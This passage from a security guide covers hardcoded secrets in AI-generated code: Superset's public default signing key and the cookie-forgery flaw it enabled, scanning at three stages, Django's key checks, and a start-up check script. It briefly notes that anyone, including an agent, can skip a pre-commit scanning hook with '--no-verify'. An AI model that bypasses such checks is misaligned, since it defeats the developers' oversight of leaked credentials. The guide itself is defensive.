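Apache Superset, an open-source program for exploring data in charts and dashboards, shows how hard it is to publish a harmless example. Superset signs its login cookies with a setting called `SECRET_KEY`, and its manual used to print the actual default, which contained the words "thisismyscretkey". Apache Superset's developers later replaced that line with this one:

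`SECRET_KEY = 'YOUR_OWN_RANDOM_GENERATED_SECRET_KEY'`

The new value is clearly a placeholder, but it works as a signing secret and is as public as the old one. Apache Superset's *Configuring Superset* still includes it, and describes copying and pasting parts of the configuration as typical.

The same page has a better example further down:

`export SUPERSET_SECRET_KEY=$(openssl rand -base64 42)`

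This line contains a command instead of a value, so everyone who copies it gets a different key. A model that memorised the line would reproduce the command, which is harmless. The owner has to save the generated key, because Superset encrypts its stored database passwords with it and couldn't read them if the command ran again at every start.

The change helps people immediately, but any effect on later models would probably be slow, because copies of the old example remain in other people's projects. The Slack test described earlier also suggests that models follow common practice more than official manuals.

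### Three places to scan

A scan can run after the agent writes the code, when the developer commits it, or when the commits reach the hosting service.

Scanning the agent's output lets the agent fix the problem straight away. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested this with four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Each model wrote Python programs for 26 prompts, a reviewing model looked for flaws, and the first model then repaired its code. Two code analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, counted the weaknesses before and after the repair.

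The repairs reduced the number of findings by 42% on average, and by 57% when the model also received the analysers' findings. The 57% may overstate the benefit, since the same analysers also graded the repairs. Opus 4.8 improved least, by 9% and 29% in the two set-ups, but its first drafts had the fewest findings. Depending on the model and set-up, 15–22% of repairs introduced a new kind of finding. Three of the 26 prompts concerned hardcoded credentials, but Surikov doesn't report their results separately.

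A scan before the commit usually runs as a hook, a small program started automatically by Git, the software that records commits. If the scanner finds a key, the hook stops the commit, so the key never enters the project's history. The scan takes seconds. But every developer has to install the hook, and anyone, including an agent, can skip it by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command.

GitHub's push protection checks commits as they arrive at the hosting service, so it doesn't depend on each developer's set-up. Developers can usually override a block by giving a reason. Otherwise, they have to remove the key from the commits already on their computer before pushing again.

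The table shows what each scan is likely to do with four values from the shop.

| Scan | `YOUR_API_KEY` | `supersecretkey` | The model-invented database password | A real payment key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code analyser, on the agent's output | Often reports it in source code | Often reports it in source code | Often reports it in source code | Often reports it in source code |
| Pattern scanner, before the commit | Misses it | Usually misses it | May report it for its high entropy score | Reports it |
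| Push protection, at GitHub | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Blocks it if GitHub knows the format |

The words "in source code" matter because Bandit reads only Python files. It could find the administrator's password in `seed.py` but none of the values in the `.env` file. Pattern scanners do read such files but usually miss `supersecretkey`, so that value could pass all three scans in `.env`.

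Adding `.env` to the list of files that Git ignores keeps the file out of new commits. That protects the real payment key, but the shop will still run with `supersecretkey`.

### How Superset came to refuse its default key

A start-up check can catch `supersecretkey` wherever it came from, because it inspects the value the program is about to use. Superset added one after gentler measures had failed.

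In October 2021, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai looked for Superset servers on the internet. Superset sends a signed cookie to anyone who opens its login page, so they could test the default signing key against that cookie without logging in. Sunkavally (2023) reports in *CVE-2023-27524* that 918 of 1,288 servers (71%) used the default key. Anyone who knew the key could forge a cookie for user number 1, who is almost always an administrator, and reach the databases connected to Superset.

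The developers responded in January 2022 with a new default, `CHANGE_ME_TO_A_COMPLEX_RANDOM_SECRET`, and a warning in the server's log. In February 2023 Horizon3.ai repeated the test with four known keys: the old default, the new one, the manual's placeholder and a key from a deployment template. It found that 2,124 of 3,176 servers (67%) used one of them. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the earlier test covered only one key and may have missed servers that used others. But most servers were still open, despite the warning and the words "CHANGE_ME" in the new default. Sunkavally concludes that users don't read documentation or logs.

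Rusackas, who writes for Preset, a company that hosts Superset for customers, also says in *Superset Security Update (default `SECRET_KEY` vulnerability)* that the developers stopped allowing the default because many people had not heeded the warnings. From version 2.1, released in April 2023, Superset exits with the message "Refusing to start due to insecure SECRET_KEY" if the default key is in use.

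A start-up check causes little trouble for a new user. Needham (2023) describes in *Apache Superset* how he ran into the check's message, found out which environment variable was missing and set it.

The start-up check added in Apache Superset's fix compares the key only with `CHANGE_ME_TO_A_COMPLEX_RANDOM_SECRET`, so a server with any of the other three known keys would still start. The check also allows the default key in debug mode.

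The same change added a new public key, `TEST_NON_DEV_SECRET`, to the settings for running Superset with Docker, and the check accepts that one too. A later version of those settings keeps the key below a comment warning owners to replace it in production, though many owners had already missed similar warnings.

Horizon3.ai's counts end before version 2.1, so they show that the warnings achieved little but don't measure the effect of the refusal. Attackers did use the flaw, and CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in January 2024, nine months after the fix, according to GCVE's *CVE-2023-27524*. The flaw is filed under CWE-1188 (insecure default initialization) and, like the Sitecore flaw, not under CWE-798.

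### Django's marked keys

Django, another Python web framework, avoids a shared default by generating a random key for every new project. It writes the key into the settings file with the prefix `django-insecure-`, a reminder that the key is in the source code and will become public if the owner publishes the project.

The command `manage.py check --deploy` warns about a key that has this prefix, fewer than 50 characters or fewer than five different characters. It would therefore flag `supersecretkey` and Superset's 36-character placeholder, but accept the public 64-character sample from Flask's manual.

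Django blocks start-up only if the key is empty. To catch the other problems, the owner has to run the command or set up an automatic check that stops the deployment when the command gives a warning.

### A start-up check for the shop

The shop's check can combine these ideas. The file below runs after the program has loaded `.env` and before it does anything else:

```
# settings.py
import os, sys

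PUBLIC = {"supersecretkey", "supersecretjwt", "dev", "password"}
MARKS = ("your_", "your-", "change", "example")
NEEDED = {                      # name: minimum length
    "PAYMENT_API_KEY": 1,
    "AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID": 1,
    "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY": 1,
    "JWT_SECRET": 43,
    "DB_PASSWORD": 43,
    "ADMIN_PASSWORD": 43,
}

def problem(name, length):
    value = os.environ.get(name, "")
    low = value.lower()
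    if not value:
        return "is not set"
    if low in PUBLIC or any(mark in low for mark in MARKS):
        return "is a placeholder or a published value"
    if len(value) < length:
        return "is too short"

errors = [f"{n} {problem(n, k)}" for n, k in NEEDED.items() if problem(n, k)]
if errors:
    sys.exit("Refusing to start:\n" + "\n".join(errors))
```

A second file, which the owner runs once for each installation, creates the three secrets that no outside service issues:

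```
# make_secrets.py
import secrets

for name in ("JWT_SECRET", "DB_PASSWORD", "ADMIN_PASSWORD"):
    print(f"{name}={secrets.token_urlsafe(32)}")
```

Python's `secrets` module is the secure counterpart of `random`. Each value contains 32 random bytes, or 256 bits, written as 43 characters. The owner replaces the old lines in `.env` with the three new ones and changes `seed.py` to read `ADMIN_PASSWORD` instead of using "password".

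With the original files, the shop would not start and would list all six values. The payment key and both halves of the AWS pair each contain one of the marks, and `supersecretkey` is on the list of public values. The database password is too short, and nobody has set `ADMIN_PASSWORD`.

The secrets come from a separate file because creating them at start-up causes other problems. Datasette, a tool for publishing data, generates a new secret each time it starts if its owner hasn't supplied one. Login cookies and API tokens therefore stop working after every restart, according to its *Configuring the secret* documentation.

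Launchpad's *Automatic SECURE_KEY generation*, a plan for a dashboard built with Django, raises two more problems. If the installer creates the key and someone later copies the installed system to many machines, those machines all share one key. Web servers also often run several copies of a program at once, and if each copy made its own key, one would reject logins that another had accepted.

The check can't tell how somebody produced a string. SailPoint's *apache superset jwt secret*, a page from an identity-security company's manual, gives this sample:

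`supersecret_jwt_key_used_to_sign_web_tokens_keep_this_safe`

It has 58 characters and none of the marks, so the shop and Django's check would both accept it. A model could also satisfy the length rule by writing 43 random-looking characters itself, so the instructions to the agent should name the generator. Finding out whether Stripe accepts the payment key still requires a test purchase, because the check doesn't cover that.

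### When the value is already in a commit

Deleting the line leaves the value in earlier commits, and rewriting the project's history doesn't change the copies other people have already downloaded. The owner should therefore assume somebody has the value and disable it.

For a live key, this means revoking it with the service that issued it. The owner would normally install a new key first to keep the shop running. If the old key is public, revoking it at once is safer, even if payments stop for a few minutes. A key that push protection blocked hasn't reached GitHub, so removing it from the local commits is enough if they haven't gone anywhere else.

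A signing secret has no issuer to revoke it, but changing it has the same effect because every token signed with the old secret stops working, as SailPoint notes for Superset. This logs out all customers and anyone using a forged token.

If the secret also encrypts stored data, the program needs both keys for a while. In Superset, the owner sets `PREVIOUS_SECRET_KEY` to the old key and runs `superset re-encrypt-secrets`. An intruder may already have read the database passwords that the old key protected, so the owner should change those too.

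It is easy to replace a password in the wrong place. The shop's `seed.py` ran only once, when the shop first started, so editing it doesn't change the administrator's account. Many database packages likewise read the password from the configuration only when they create the database. The old passwords keep working until the owner changes the administrator's password in the shop's user table and the database password in the database.

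The owner should also look for signs that somebody has used the value. This is difficult with a forged login because it looks like an ordinary one in the records. For Superset, Sunkavally recommends looking for unusual administrator actions, such as new database connections or data exports. He also warns that an intruder who controls the server can erase the traces.
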